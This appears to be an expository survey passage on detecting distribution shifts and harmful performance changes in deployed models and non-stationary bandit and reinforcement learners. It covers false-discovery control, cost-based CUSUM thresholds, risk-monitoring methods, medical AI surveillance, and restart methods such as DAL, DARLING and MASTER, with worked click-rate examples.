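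A learner that restarts completely after any alarm only needs to know that something has changed. If it resets arms one by one, it also matters how many of the reported changes are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that separate ARL guarantees roughly control the average number of false alarms, but that it may be more useful to control the share of reports that are false, whose expected value is the false discovery rate.

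*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that a detector with a finite ARL cannot control the false discovery rate in the usual sense. If nothing has changed and the user waits for the first report, every change in that report is false, so the false discovery rate is 100% however long the wait. The paper proposes limiting "error over patience", the false discovery rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A user who will accept a rate of 5% over an expected 10,000 observations sets the limit at $\alpha$ = 0.05/10,000, or one in 200,000.

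One of their procedures gives every data stream an e-detector and lowers the threshold when several e-detectors are high together. With $K$ streams, it reports the $r$ strongest if each has a value of at least $K/(r\alpha)$. Among 20 streams, the e-detector for a single changed stream must reach 4 million, but if five streams change together, each needs to reach only 800,000. For falls to 30%, they reach the lower threshold about nine observations sooner. In simulations with fixed change-points, this procedure reported sooner than a version of CUSUM adjusted for time, and it found more of the true changes. Detectors that only test whether any stream has changed can be faster still, because they don't have to identify which ones.

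### Setting a threshold from costs

If the site can put a price on both mistakes, the classical formula also tells it which ARL to choose. Let $c$ be the cost of a needless restart, $g$ the loss per showing while a change goes undetected, and $M$ the average number of showings between changes. With an ARL of $\gamma$, the expected loss per $M$ showings is about

$$\frac{cM}{\gamma}+\frac{g\ln\gamma}{D},$$

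which is smallest at

$$\gamma^{*}=\frac{cMD}{g}.$$

Suppose that after a restart the site shows each offer to 250 visitors before it settles on one. If nothing has changed, the 250 showings of B lose 25 clicks, so $c$ is 25. When A falls to 30%, each further showing of A loses 0.2 clicks compared with B, so $g$ is 0.2. If such a fall comes once every 20,000 showings, the best ARL is 25 × 20,000 × 0.184/0.2, or about 460,000. That corresponds to a CUSUM threshold of 13.0. The expected losses per 20,000 showings, apart from the restart that each real change requires, are:

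| ARL | Delay | Clicks lost to delay | Clicks lost to needless restarts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| 460,000 | 71 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 15.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

Setting the ARL too high does much less damage than setting it too low, because delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL, while the number of needless restarts is inversely proportional to it. If the site's operators are unsure how often changes occur, they should therefore lean towards a high threshold. Rough estimates of the clicks lost are also enough. If a needless restart lost 10,000 clicks instead of 25, the best detector would take only about 33 more showings to react.

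The result also agrees with Shiryaev's Bayesian rule, which raises an alarm once a change is probable enough. The best ARL is about 23 times the average time between changes, which corresponds to raising the alarm when the odds that A's rate has fallen reach 23 to 1, a probability of 96%.

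## Which changes should raise an alarm?

Many real changes leave A the better offer, although the estimates in the previous section assumed that none do. If A's click rate falls from 60% to 55%, A still beats B's 50%, and the site should keep showing it. But a detector designed for such a small fall, with an ARL of 10,000, would raise an alarm after roughly 1,800 showings. The site would then restart and show each offer to 250 visitors, losing about 12 clicks. B would come out ahead by chance in about 13% of such trials, so the restart could leave the site with the worse offer.

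A change is harmful if it lowers the performance of a deployed model or policy by more than a stated tolerance, and benign otherwise. A test for any kind of change does not distinguish harmful changes from benign ones, and it can also miss harmful changes.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas demonstrated both faults in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They simulated a classifier that is optimal when 25% of cases belong to class 1. If that share rises to 75%, the classifier's error rate doubles from about 13% to 26%. Conformal test martingales did not react when this shift was present from the start. They also failed to separate mild drift from serious drift. In one test, the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, by 5 percentage points every 75 cases, and the error rate never went much above 18%. In another, the share rose at the same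 pace from 50% to 85%, and the error rate reached about 29%. The martingales behaved much the same in both tests and consistently detected only a much sharper drift.

### Tracking the error rate directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing the model's performance instead. The risk of a model is its expected loss, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Their hypotheses are

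$$H_0: R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},\qquad H_1: R_T>R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

Here $R_S$ is the risk under the original conditions, $R_T$ is the risk after deployment, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest increase that the user will accept. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before launch, use a labelled sample to compute an upper confidence bound $U_S$ on the original risk. The bound is too low with probability at most $\delta_S$.
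2. After launch, update a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the current risk as labels arrive. The probability that this bound is ever too high is at most $\delta_T$.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t>U_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. The lower bound can come from betting, in which case it is the smallest risk against which a gambler has not yet won $1/\delta_T$ units.

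For the site, the loss is 1 when a visitor ignores A. Suppose 1,000 showings before launch gave an average loss of 40%, and the site allows a 2.5% chance of each kind of error. Hoeffding's inequality then adds 4.3 percentage points for uncertainty about the original risk. A tolerance of 10 points is reasonable because A has to fall that far before B catches up. Together these put the alarm limit at 54.3%. If A's click rate falls to 30%, its loss rises to 70%, and a gambler who starts at the fall and makes the best bet needs about 72 showings to push the lower bound past the limit. The same gambler needs only about 20 to reject the stricter claim that A's click rate is still at least 60%. The tolerance and the uncertainty about the old rate slow detection considerably, but they also mean that a drop in the click rate to 55% will almost never raise an alarm.

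In experiments with images, the harm was hard to guess from the size of the visible change. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and counted a change as harmful if performance fell by more than 10 points. Moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, but blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them was not. People would probably find the movement easiest to cope with. In another test, a model gave each photograph a set of possible labels that was designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently lowered that coverage by more than 5 points.

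When conditions keep changing, this method tests the average risk since launch, which brings back belief inertia. If A keeps its 60% rate for 1,000 showings after launch and then falls to 30%, its average loss takes about 910 more showings to reach the 54.3% limit. Starting a new test at every observation, as an e-detector does, fixes this but provides only an ARL guarantee.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test a stricter claim, which is that the expected loss, given the past, is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. Their gambler uses the earlier bet for rewards with a known range, applied to losses, so the wealth is

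$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\big),\qquad 0\le\lambda_i<1/\varepsilon,$$

where $z_i$ is the loss at step $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. The limit on false alarms therefore holds whatever form the change takes, even if the observations depend on one another.

The bet, rather than the hypothesis, is now slow to respond to a change, because Timans and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ to zero whenever the average loss so far is below $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10%, and the loss averages 5% for 1,000 decisions and then jumps to 20%. The running average takes 500 more decisions to reach 10%, and the gambler bets nothing until then. If the average covers only a window of the last 50 decisions, betting starts after about 17. Timans and colleagues used such windows in their experiments, but they warn that windows can make false alarms more likely.

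The monitor was tested on photographs with a growing share of outliers, on satellite images from the last five years of a 16-year collection, and on about 12,000 records from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. Each test had 50 runs, with the risk limit and the permitted false-alarm probability both set at 10%. The monitor had the shortest delays of the methods that control false alarms. Simply comparing the running average with the limit tracked the true risk well but gave too many false alarms.

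### Adjusting for a change in the inputs

WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, keeps the conformal approach but tries to discount changes in the mix of inputs. It runs one monitor that ranks only the inputs, such as patients' ages, and another that ranks prediction errors. When the input monitor passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses it to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. It then weights the reference errors to match the new mix.

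In the earlier example with two types of customers, the share of returning customers falls from two-thirds to one-sixth. WATCH would count each old showing to a returning customer 0.25 times and each old showing to a new customer 2.5 times. The weighted click rate of the old data is then 30%, the same as the current rate, so there is no reason for an alarm.

But the site may still need an alarm, because B draws clicks from 50% of both types, and a site that shows everyone the same offer should now switch to B. WATCH tests whether reweighted old data still describe the new data, and a model can pass that test while its performance falls. It can also fail while its performance improves, because the test responds to unusually small errors as well as large ones.

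Together, the two monitors help diagnose the cause. If both react, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the error monitor reacts, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value 90% of the time, as intended. On average over 200 runs, a standard conformal monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In tests with brightened photographs, WATCH raised no alarm under mild or moderate corruption, but it did when 70% of the images had the most severe corruption.

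They also measured how many observations each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The risk test is Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with a tolerance of zero. The columns without restarts limit the probability of any false alarm to 1%, and those with restarts guarantee an ARL of 20,000:

| Data | WATCH | Risk test | WATCH with restarts | Risk test with restarts |
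|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as the risk test. With restarts, most of the difference disappeared, and on the bicycle data the two were equally fast. Restarts cut the risk test's delay by about three-quarters but WATCH's by less than a fifth, so the risk test was probably slow mainly because the average risk changes slowly. Restarting the risk test takes much more computation, since the work grows with the square of the number of observations.

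Diagnosing a change is useful if different causes need different remedies. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) simulates an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A worn camera needs replacing, while a new airport requires retraining. The worn camera changes the images but not the distribution of the aircraft's estimated deviations from the centre line, and the new airport changes both. Each of the paper's monitors trains a neural network to tell old data from new, and multiplies a gambler's money by 1.46 for a correct guess and 0.54 for a wrong one. Reaching the threshold of 100 takes 13 steps even if every guess is correct. The monitors took 15 steps on average to identify a worn camera and 22 to identify a new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for conformal martingales.

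### When no labels arrive

All the risk monitors described so far need data on whether the model was right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to do without this information in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their method, D3M, relies on the idea that models that agree on familiar cases tend to disagree on cases where they are likely to fail.

D3M trains a classifier whose last layer has a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed ones, so it can draw many slightly different sets of predictions. For each of many batches of familiar cases, it records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. After launch, it computes the same figure for each batch of new cases and raises an alarm if that figure is higher than, say, 90% of the rates from familiar batches. It needs neither labels nor the original training data at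 that stage.

With batches of 50 cases and a 10% false-alarm rate, D3M detected harmful shifts 69% of the time in heart disease data from different hospitals, 74% in a new set of everyday photographs and 99% in tissue images. Detectron, an older method that must keep the training data and retrain models during monitoring, detected them 82%, 83% and 96% of the time. D3M's results for heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

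Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that also included other age groups, its accuracy fell, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives.

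D3M cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the same kinds of visitors stop clicking on A, the inputs and the models' predictions stay the same, so the rate of disagreement does too. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the rule linking inputs to labels has not changed.

Even under that assumption, the paper's theory does not show that more disagreement means more error. Its lemma applies only if disagreement rises by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's original error and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Disagreement is such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than $\kappa$, and no real shift meets the lemma's condition. The case for D3M therefore rests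 on its experiments.

D3M's false-alarm rate also applies to a single batch. A hospital that tests one batch a month at a 10% false-alarm rate has about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

The four methods need the following:

| Method | What it must observe | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk test | Labels, possibly late, and a labelled sample from before launch | Bounded losses and independent observations |
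| Betting against a risk limit | A label after each decision | Bounded losses |
| WATCH | Inputs and labels | Independent observations and correct weights for the new mix of inputs |
| D3M | Inputs only, in batches | An unchanged link between inputs and labels |

### When does a bandit need to start again?

A change in rewards matters to a bandit learner only if it alters which arm is worth playing. The risk of the arm it is playing is therefore the wrong quantity to monitor, although it is easy to monitor because the reward serves as the label. As explained earlier, A's losses do not reveal an improvement in B. They can also jump while A is still the better offer, for example if a holiday halves both rates.

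*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) counts only the rounds at which a different arm becomes the best. With $S$ such rounds, its method has a dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not require $S$ in advance. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) independently achieved the same rate with a narrower definition of change, which also ignores switches too brief or too small to matter.

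Let $\delta_t(a)$ be the gap between arm $a$ and the best arm in round $t$. Suk and Kpotufe say that an arm has significant regret over the rounds from $s_1$ to $s_2$ if

$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2}\delta_t(a)\;\ge\;\sqrt{K\,(s_2-s_1)}.$$

An arm is safe until its regret over some interval reaches a threshold. This threshold is of the same order as the regret that any learner risks when it learns $K$ arms from scratch over that many rounds, so until an arm reaches it, a restart would not clearly have reduced regret. A significant shift occurs when no safe arm is left, and all arms then count as safe again.

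Suppose A has led B by 10 points for well over 200 rounds, which is long enough for B to become unsafe. A significant shift then occurs as soon as A becomes unsafe too:

| Change | Significant shift? |
|---|---|
| A falls from 60% to 55% | No, A is still best |
| B falls from 50% to 40% | No, A is still best |
| Both rates halve | No, A is still best |
| A falls to 30% for 40 rounds, then recovers | No, the loss of 8 clicks is below the threshold of 8.9 |
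| A falls to 30% for good | Yes, after about 50 rounds |
| B rises to 80% for good | Yes, after about 50 rounds |
| A declines steadily to 30% over 3,000 rounds | Yes, about 880 rounds after A falls below B |

The steady decline counts as only one significant shift, although it contains 3,000 change-points. With $\tilde L$ significant shifts, Suk and Kpotufe's method, META, has regret of order $\sqrt{(\tilde L+1)KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. It also achieves the best possible regret rate for drift, so the user can apply the same method to abrupt and gradual change without knowing which to expect.

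The bound in the main theorem includes a factor of $(\ln T)^3$, which is about 780 for 10,000 rounds. A refined version reduces this factor to about 22 for two arms, ignoring constants. Because these factors are large, the bound describes how regret grows in very long runs but guarantees little in a run of ordinary length.

A learner can't compute $\delta_t(a)$ directly because it doesn't know the best arm's mean reward, so META instead estimates the accumulated difference between pairs of arms. A holiday that lowers every rate by 20 points leaves this difference unchanged, so it does not trigger a restart. The estimate requires fresh trials of arms the learner has dropped. The next section explains how to schedule these trials. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) extends the definition to infinitely many arms, such as all possible prices, where similar arms have similar rewards. The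 regret is then of order $\tilde L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### The case for monitoring medical AI

In medicine, a missed decline can harm patients, and a false alarm can take a useful tool out of service. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test deployed models with methods that have known error rates. It cites a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a post-deployment surveillance plan. The review looked at gaps in reporting, so some makers may monitor their tools without reporting a plan.

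According to Dolin and colleagues, most checks are now manual and sporadic, and clinicians may notice a decline in performance only after it has done significant harm. In its guidance, the FDA already calls for statistically valid monitoring of performance in use. Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. One performance test checks whether accuracy has dropped by more than a set tolerance since launch, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Another checks whether accuracy has fallen below a fixed minimum, which matters more to a regulator.

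The main practical objection is that labels are expensive, late or missing. A model that predicts death within 14 days can't be scored until two weeks after each prediction. A hospital that admits 50 patients a day will have used the model on 700 more by then. Developers can substitute quicker outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but the link between the substitute and the real outcome may change. They can also pay experts to label only the most informative cases.

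An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for one patient in ten and stays at 90% for the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 3 points, and a test with a 5-point tolerance will not raise an alarm. Testing each group separately would reveal the decline, but it requires more labels and a correction for the number of tests.

A successful model can look like a failing one. If a correct warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the monitor may record the warning as an error. Timans and colleagues similarly argue that an effective model should change the world it operates in, so some shift in the data is a sign of success.

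Some developers would rather let the model keep learning than test it. Dolin and colleagues object that this also needs frequent labels, can make the model follow random fluctuations and leaves regulators without a fixed version to assess. They also reject conformal monitors because medical data are rarely exchangeable. This objection is less convincing, because all the tests they list as alternatives make the stronger assumption that observations in each period are independent and come from one distribution. Most of those tests also assume a sample size fixed in advance, so if a hospital applied them every week, its chance of having had a false alarm would rise with each test.

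## How can a bandit detect changes in arms it rarely tries?

A change detector needs observations, and a good bandit learner gathers few from arms that look worse. Suppose offer A draws clicks from 60% of visitors and offer B from 10%, and the site runs UCB for 10,000 visitors. In the second half of the run, UCB shows B roughly once every 1,300 visitors. If B's rate jumps to 80%, no test can detect the change before the site next shows B.

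The usual remedy is forced exploration. The site shows every offer to some visitors on a schedule, even offers the policy would not select, and tests their responses for change. Showing an inferior offer reduces reward, so the site should schedule these showings no more often than necessary.

Besson and colleagues describe two special cases in which a learner doesn't need to force extra tries of neglected arms. If all arms change significantly at every change-point, the learner can detect the change from the arm it is already playing. If rewards can only fall, a neglected arm can become the best only when the current favourite declines, and the learner can detect that decline from the favourite's rewards. Methods designed for these cases can achieve logarithmic regret on some problems. Garivier and Moulines proved a trade-off that implies these methods can't also do well when a neglected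 arm may improve.

### How often should the learner probe?

Return to the case in which A stays at 60% and B rises from 50% to 80%. Let $p$ be the share of visitors who see B as a probe. Before the rise, each probe loses 0.1 clicks. After it, a detector with an ARL of 10,000 needs about 50 showings of B, which takes $50/p$ visitors, and the site loses about 0.2 clicks on each of them. If such a rise happens once every $M$ visitors, the expected loss over that period is about

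$$0.1\,pM+\frac{0.2\times 50}{p}.$$

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. For $M$ = 20,000, that happens when the site shows B to about 7% of visitors:

| Share of visitors who see B | Visitors before the alarm | Clicks lost to probing | Clicks lost to delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 3% | 1,667 | 60 | 333 | 393 |
| 7% | 714 | 140 | 143 | 283 |
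| 20% | 250 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

The same calculation works for $K$ arms and $N$ changes in $T$ rounds. If the detector needs $n$ observations and a wrong choice costs about $g$, the loss is roughly $g(KpT+nN/p)$. The best rate and the resulting regret are then

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{nN}{KT}},\qquad 2g\sqrt{nKNT}.$$

Besson and colleagues give the same scaling, with each arm tried about every $\sqrt{KT/N}$ rounds. Since $n$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, the regret is close to the order of $\sqrt{KNT}$ that no learner can avoid. Probing at twice or half the ideal rate raises the total regret by only a quarter.

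The learner usually doesn't know the number of changes $N$, but it can count the changes it detects. AdSwitch, for example, explores in proportion to the square root of that count. To check a discarded arm, it picks a change size $\Delta$ at random and plays the arm about $1/\Delta^2$ times in a row, which is enough to detect a change of that size. It picks larger sizes more often, so it checks frequently for large changes, which take few plays to detect, and only occasionally for small ones.

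### GLR-klUCB

Besson and colleagues' method, GLR-klUCB, combines forced exploration with the GLR test and klUCB, a version of UCB with tighter confidence bounds. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, such as CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB, it doesn't require the size of the smallest change to set up its test.

It comes in two versions. After an alarm about one arm, the global version discards the data on all arms, and the local version discards only that arm's data. The global version has regret of order

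$$\frac{\sqrt{KNT\ln T}}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the smallest change. If that is 10 percentage points, the division by $\Delta^2$ multiplies the bound by 100. Besson and colleagues therefore claim a near-optimal rate only for "easy" problems, with few and large changes. They proved slightly weaker results for the local version, and both versions did well in their simulations.

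Forced exploration doesn't always help in practice. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) compared GLR-klUCB with learners that used the same test but no forced exploration, on problems with five arms and 100,000 rounds. The learners without it often had lower regret. In the hardest setting, the worst arm repeatedly rose to between 0.5 and 5 percentage points above the best one. With about ten changes per run, plain UCB with a detector declared 3.8 changes on average, GLR-klUCB declared 1.5, and klUCB without forced exploration declared 1.3.

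UCB's bonus probably explains much of this. In the earlier example with two offers 10 points apart, UCB shows the worse offer about once for every three times it shows the better one, and it divides its trials more evenly when the arms are closer. In such cases, forced trials reduce reward and add little information. They matter more when an arm looks so bad that the learner has almost stopped trying it, as in the example where B has a 10% click rate.

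### Detection Augmented Learning, step by step

Huang and colleagues turned this design into a general recipe for multi-armed bandits, in which the designer can choose any learner and any detector that meet certain conditions. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, extended it to many other kinds of bandit problem. Their method, DAL, works as follows:

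1. Before the run, the designer chooses a small set of probe actions. For the site, these are the two offers.
2. At the start and after every restart, DAL plays each probe action once and records the reward in a separate history for that action.
3. A stationary learner, such as UCB, then makes the choices until the next round of probes is due. It never receives the probe rewards, and its clock stops while DAL is probing.
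4. Whenever a history gains an observation, DAL runs a GLR test on it, or a version of Shiryaev-Roberts that adds up the evidence from every possible split.
5. If any history triggers an alarm, DAL erases the learner's memory and all the histories, raises the exploration rate and goes back to step 2.

In problems without contexts, the exploration rate before the $k$th restart is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sqrt{kN_e}}{2\sqrt{T}\,(\ln T)^2},$$

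where $N_e$ is the number of probe actions. DAL probes all of them once every $N_e/\alpha_k$ rounds. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ does the same job as AdSwitch's count of detected changes.

Keeping the two sets of data apart wastes some information but simplifies the theory. The problem is stationary between restarts, so any regret bound already proved for the learner on stationary problems still applies there.

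DAL also restarts completely, even if only one arm has changed and the best arm is still the same. Huang and colleagues argue that finding out which arm is now best takes about as much effort as learning from scratch. They add that resetting only some arms has no clear practical advantage unless the designer knows what kinds of change to expect, and that it is sometimes worse. But their argument is about worst-case rates. In the earlier example where A falls only to 55%, a full restart still loses the site clicks and gains nothing.

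#### Choosing what to probe

A learner with thousands of actions can't probe them all, but probing a few may be enough. Suppose each action has ten features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner then needs only ten probe actions, if none of their feature vectors is a linear combination of the others. Any change in the weights that alters some action's mean reward also alters the mean reward of at least one of the ten.

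The right probes also depend on the feedback. Suppose the learner picks three items out of eight and receives the sum of their rewards. Three trios can cover all eight items, but if one item improves and another in the same trio gets worse by the same amount, that trio's total stays the same. DAL needs eight suitably chosen trios to rule out such cancellation. If the learner observes each item's reward separately, three trios are enough.

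When actions form a continuous range, such as all possible prices, DAL probes a grid of them. The grid's spacing determines which changes DAL can detect, because a change confined to prices between two grid points affects neither point.

### What DAL's guarantee assumes

If the stationary learner's regret over $n$ rounds is at most $R_{\mathcal B}(n)$, then in problems without contexts DAL's regret with $N$ changes is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

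$$(N+1)\,R_{\mathcal B}\!\left(\frac{T}{N+1}\right)+\bar\Delta\sqrt{N_e(N+1)T},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the largest possible loss in a round. The first term is the bound for a learner that restarts at exactly the right moments. The second covers probing and detection delay, which the exploration rate balances as in the calculation for offer B. For many learners the first term is at least as large as the second. DAL's regret then has the same order as if someone had announced every change.

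The theorem requires each change to shift the mean of at least one monitored history by some minimum amount. The changes must also be far enough apart, because the detector needs enough observations from before and after each change, and each history is guaranteed only one observation per round of probes.

The second condition is very hard to meet. With two offers, the formula puts $2\sqrt{2T}(\ln T)^2$ visitors between rounds of probes. For a run of 10,000 visitors, the interval is 24,000, so the site would never probe again after the initial probes unless it restarted. For a run of a million, the interval is 540,000. If the detector needed 50 observations of B from before the first change, no run shorter than about five billion visitors could meet the condition. DAL needs no advance information about the changes, but its theorem doesn't cover runs of ordinary length that contain a change.

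If visitors differ, each combination of context and probe action has its own history, so changes must be even further apart. A visitor type that makes up 1% of traffic provides, on average, one observation per hundred rounds of probes.

### How DAL performs in tests

The experiments used a more practical version of DAL. Its tests allowed a false-alarm probability of $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the theorem requires less than $1/T$. Over 50,000 rounds, these limits are 0.4% and 0.002%. In problems with finitely many actions, DAL also tested the rewards from the learner's own choices. With ten probe actions and 50,000 rounds, the interval between sets of probes starts at about 166,000 rounds, longer than the whole run, so most of the evidence in those tests must have come from the learner's own choices. The results are therefore stronger evidence for detection and restarts than for forced exploration.

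Gerogiannis and colleagues ran DAL 15 times on each of eleven artificial benchmarks. Runs averaged about 9, 76 or 660 changes, which could fall arbitrarily close together. DAL had lower regret than the competing methods, including some that received information about the changes in advance. Its lead was largest when the environment stayed stable for long periods. When changes were frequent, it missed more of them and its lead narrowed. On nine real datasets, including advertising clicks, share prices and COVID-19 treatments, DAL performed best or about as well as the best method.

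#### The reversal under strong drift

Another experiment tested DAL under continual drift against WeightUCB, which gives old data less weight. The weights that determine the rewards took a random step in every round. Only WeightUCB received the true amount of variation in each run.

DAL did better than WeightUCB when the drift was slow. At the smallest step sizes, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in the problem with S-shaped rewards and 3.4 times DAL's in the one with yes-or-no rewards. When each step is small compared with the noise, recent data look almost stationary, and DAL restarts only once the accumulated change is large enough to detect. Fast drift makes the learner's estimates useless before there is enough evidence for the test to detect the change. WeightUCB overtook DAL when the largest step exceeded about 0.1 in the linear problem and about 1 in the problem with yes-or-no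 rewards. With S-shaped rewards, WeightUCB was still 3–4% worse at the largest step size.

The drift at the crossover was extremely fast. In the linear problem, a single round could move the weight vector by a tenth of its maximum length of 1. If click rates moved this quickly, A and B could swap rank many times in a few hundred visits. The result favours DAL for most plausible rates of drift, although the test compared it with only one other method and used only one kind of random movement.

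### Fixed or learned probing

DAL normally probes in a fixed order, so actions that reveal nothing about a change get as many trials as those that reveal a lot. Gerogiannis and colleagues also tried treating the choice of probe as a separate bandit problem, with evidence of change as the reward. They grouped the forced trials into blocks one and a half times as long as the list of probes. Each block starts with one trial of every probe, and the remaining trials go to the probes with the highest scores. A probe's score is its GLR statistic per observation, plus a bonus if its evidence is still fluctuating.

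In this test the detectors used only forced trials. Since the theorem's schedule would have produced hardly any of these, DAL must have probed more often than it prescribes. The results were as follows, with 15 runs for the two shorter lengths and 10 for the others:

| Rounds | Regret, fixed order | Regret, learned order | Changes detected, fixed | Changes detected, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
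| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 | 13.1 | 13.9 |

The learned order cut the average detection delay from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 in the shortest runs and from 7,482 to 3,288 in the longest. Faster detection reduced regret by 12–13% in the two longest settings, where stable periods last longer and each probe gets more trials, but did not reduce it at 50,000 rounds. Detection from forced trials alone was still unreliable in the short runs, where DAL with the fixed order missed almost half of the 9.3 changes that occurred on average.

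### Reinforcement learning and DARLING

In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the current reward, but in reinforcement learning it also affects the situation, or state, the learner faces next. For example, a warehouse robot that turns left ends up in a different aisle, with different options. So besides the rewards, the state an action leads to can also change, as when someone blocks an aisle.

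*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adapts DAL to tasks that consist of repeated episodes with a fixed number of steps. In most episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learner acts and learns. At set intervals, DARLING acts at random for a whole episode, and the learner doesn't train on that episode. DARLING keeps a history of rewards for each combination of state, action and step. It also records which state came next, with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other. A GLR test runs on every history, and any alarm resets the learner and all the histories.

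Probing is harder when the learner has to reach a state before it can test anything there. DARLING's guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state at every step with some minimum probability. In a combination lock with ten stages and two buttons, where one wrong press ends the episode, random presses open the lock about once in 1,000 episodes. If DARLING probed in one episode out of 100, its probes would reach the state behind the lock about once in 100,000 episodes.

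When the states are reachable and the changes are far enough apart, DARLING's regret has the order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes. The paper proves a lower bound of the same order, so no method can have a better worst-case rate. A second version handles tasks with very many states, if rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. After each restart it acts at random for a while to find out which combinations of state and action it can reach often, and then monitors only those.

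DARLING earned the highest total reward in every test with abrupt changes, across ten benchmarks with 50,000 episodes each, and it also did well under drift. As with DAL, the theorem doesn't explain these results, because almost all the tests violated its assumptions. In a task with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the theorem's schedule would start at a rate of one random episode in 586. Without restarts, that gives about 85 random episodes in the whole run, or an average of about 0.2 observations for each combination of state, action and step.

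Complete restarts may also be more wasteful in reinforcement learning than in bandits, because there is more to relearn. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that partial or better-timed restarts cut dynamic regret by up to 91% compared with a method that forgets everything on a schedule.

### MASTER and the dispute about it

Wei and Luo (2021) had already proposed a general method, MASTER, in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. MASTER converts a suitable learner for stationary environments into one for changing environments, without information about how much the environment changes. Wei and Luo presented a proof that its dynamic regret has the best possible order. Their theorem doesn't require changes to be large or far apart, so if it is correct, it is stronger than the theorems for DAL and DARLING.

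MASTER infers changes from the learner's performance instead of monitoring each arm. It divides time into blocks and schedules copies of the learner within them, with random starting times and various lengths. The shortest copy scheduled for a given round makes the choice, while the others wait. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. MASTER then applies two tests:

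- Test 1 raises an alarm if a copy's average reward is far above the lowest estimate in the block, which suggests that some option has improved.
- Test 2 raises an alarm if average rewards are far below the estimates, so that the learner is losing more than its regret bound allows in a stable environment.

"Far" turns out to mean very far. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli showed in their 2024 paper that the margin for Test 1 is at least

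$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T+1)\ln T}{\sqrt{T}},$$

and the margin for Test 2 is at least a third of that. For a million rounds, the two margins are about 15.6 and 5.2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences can never exceed 1, and neither test can raise an alarm whatever happens to the arms.

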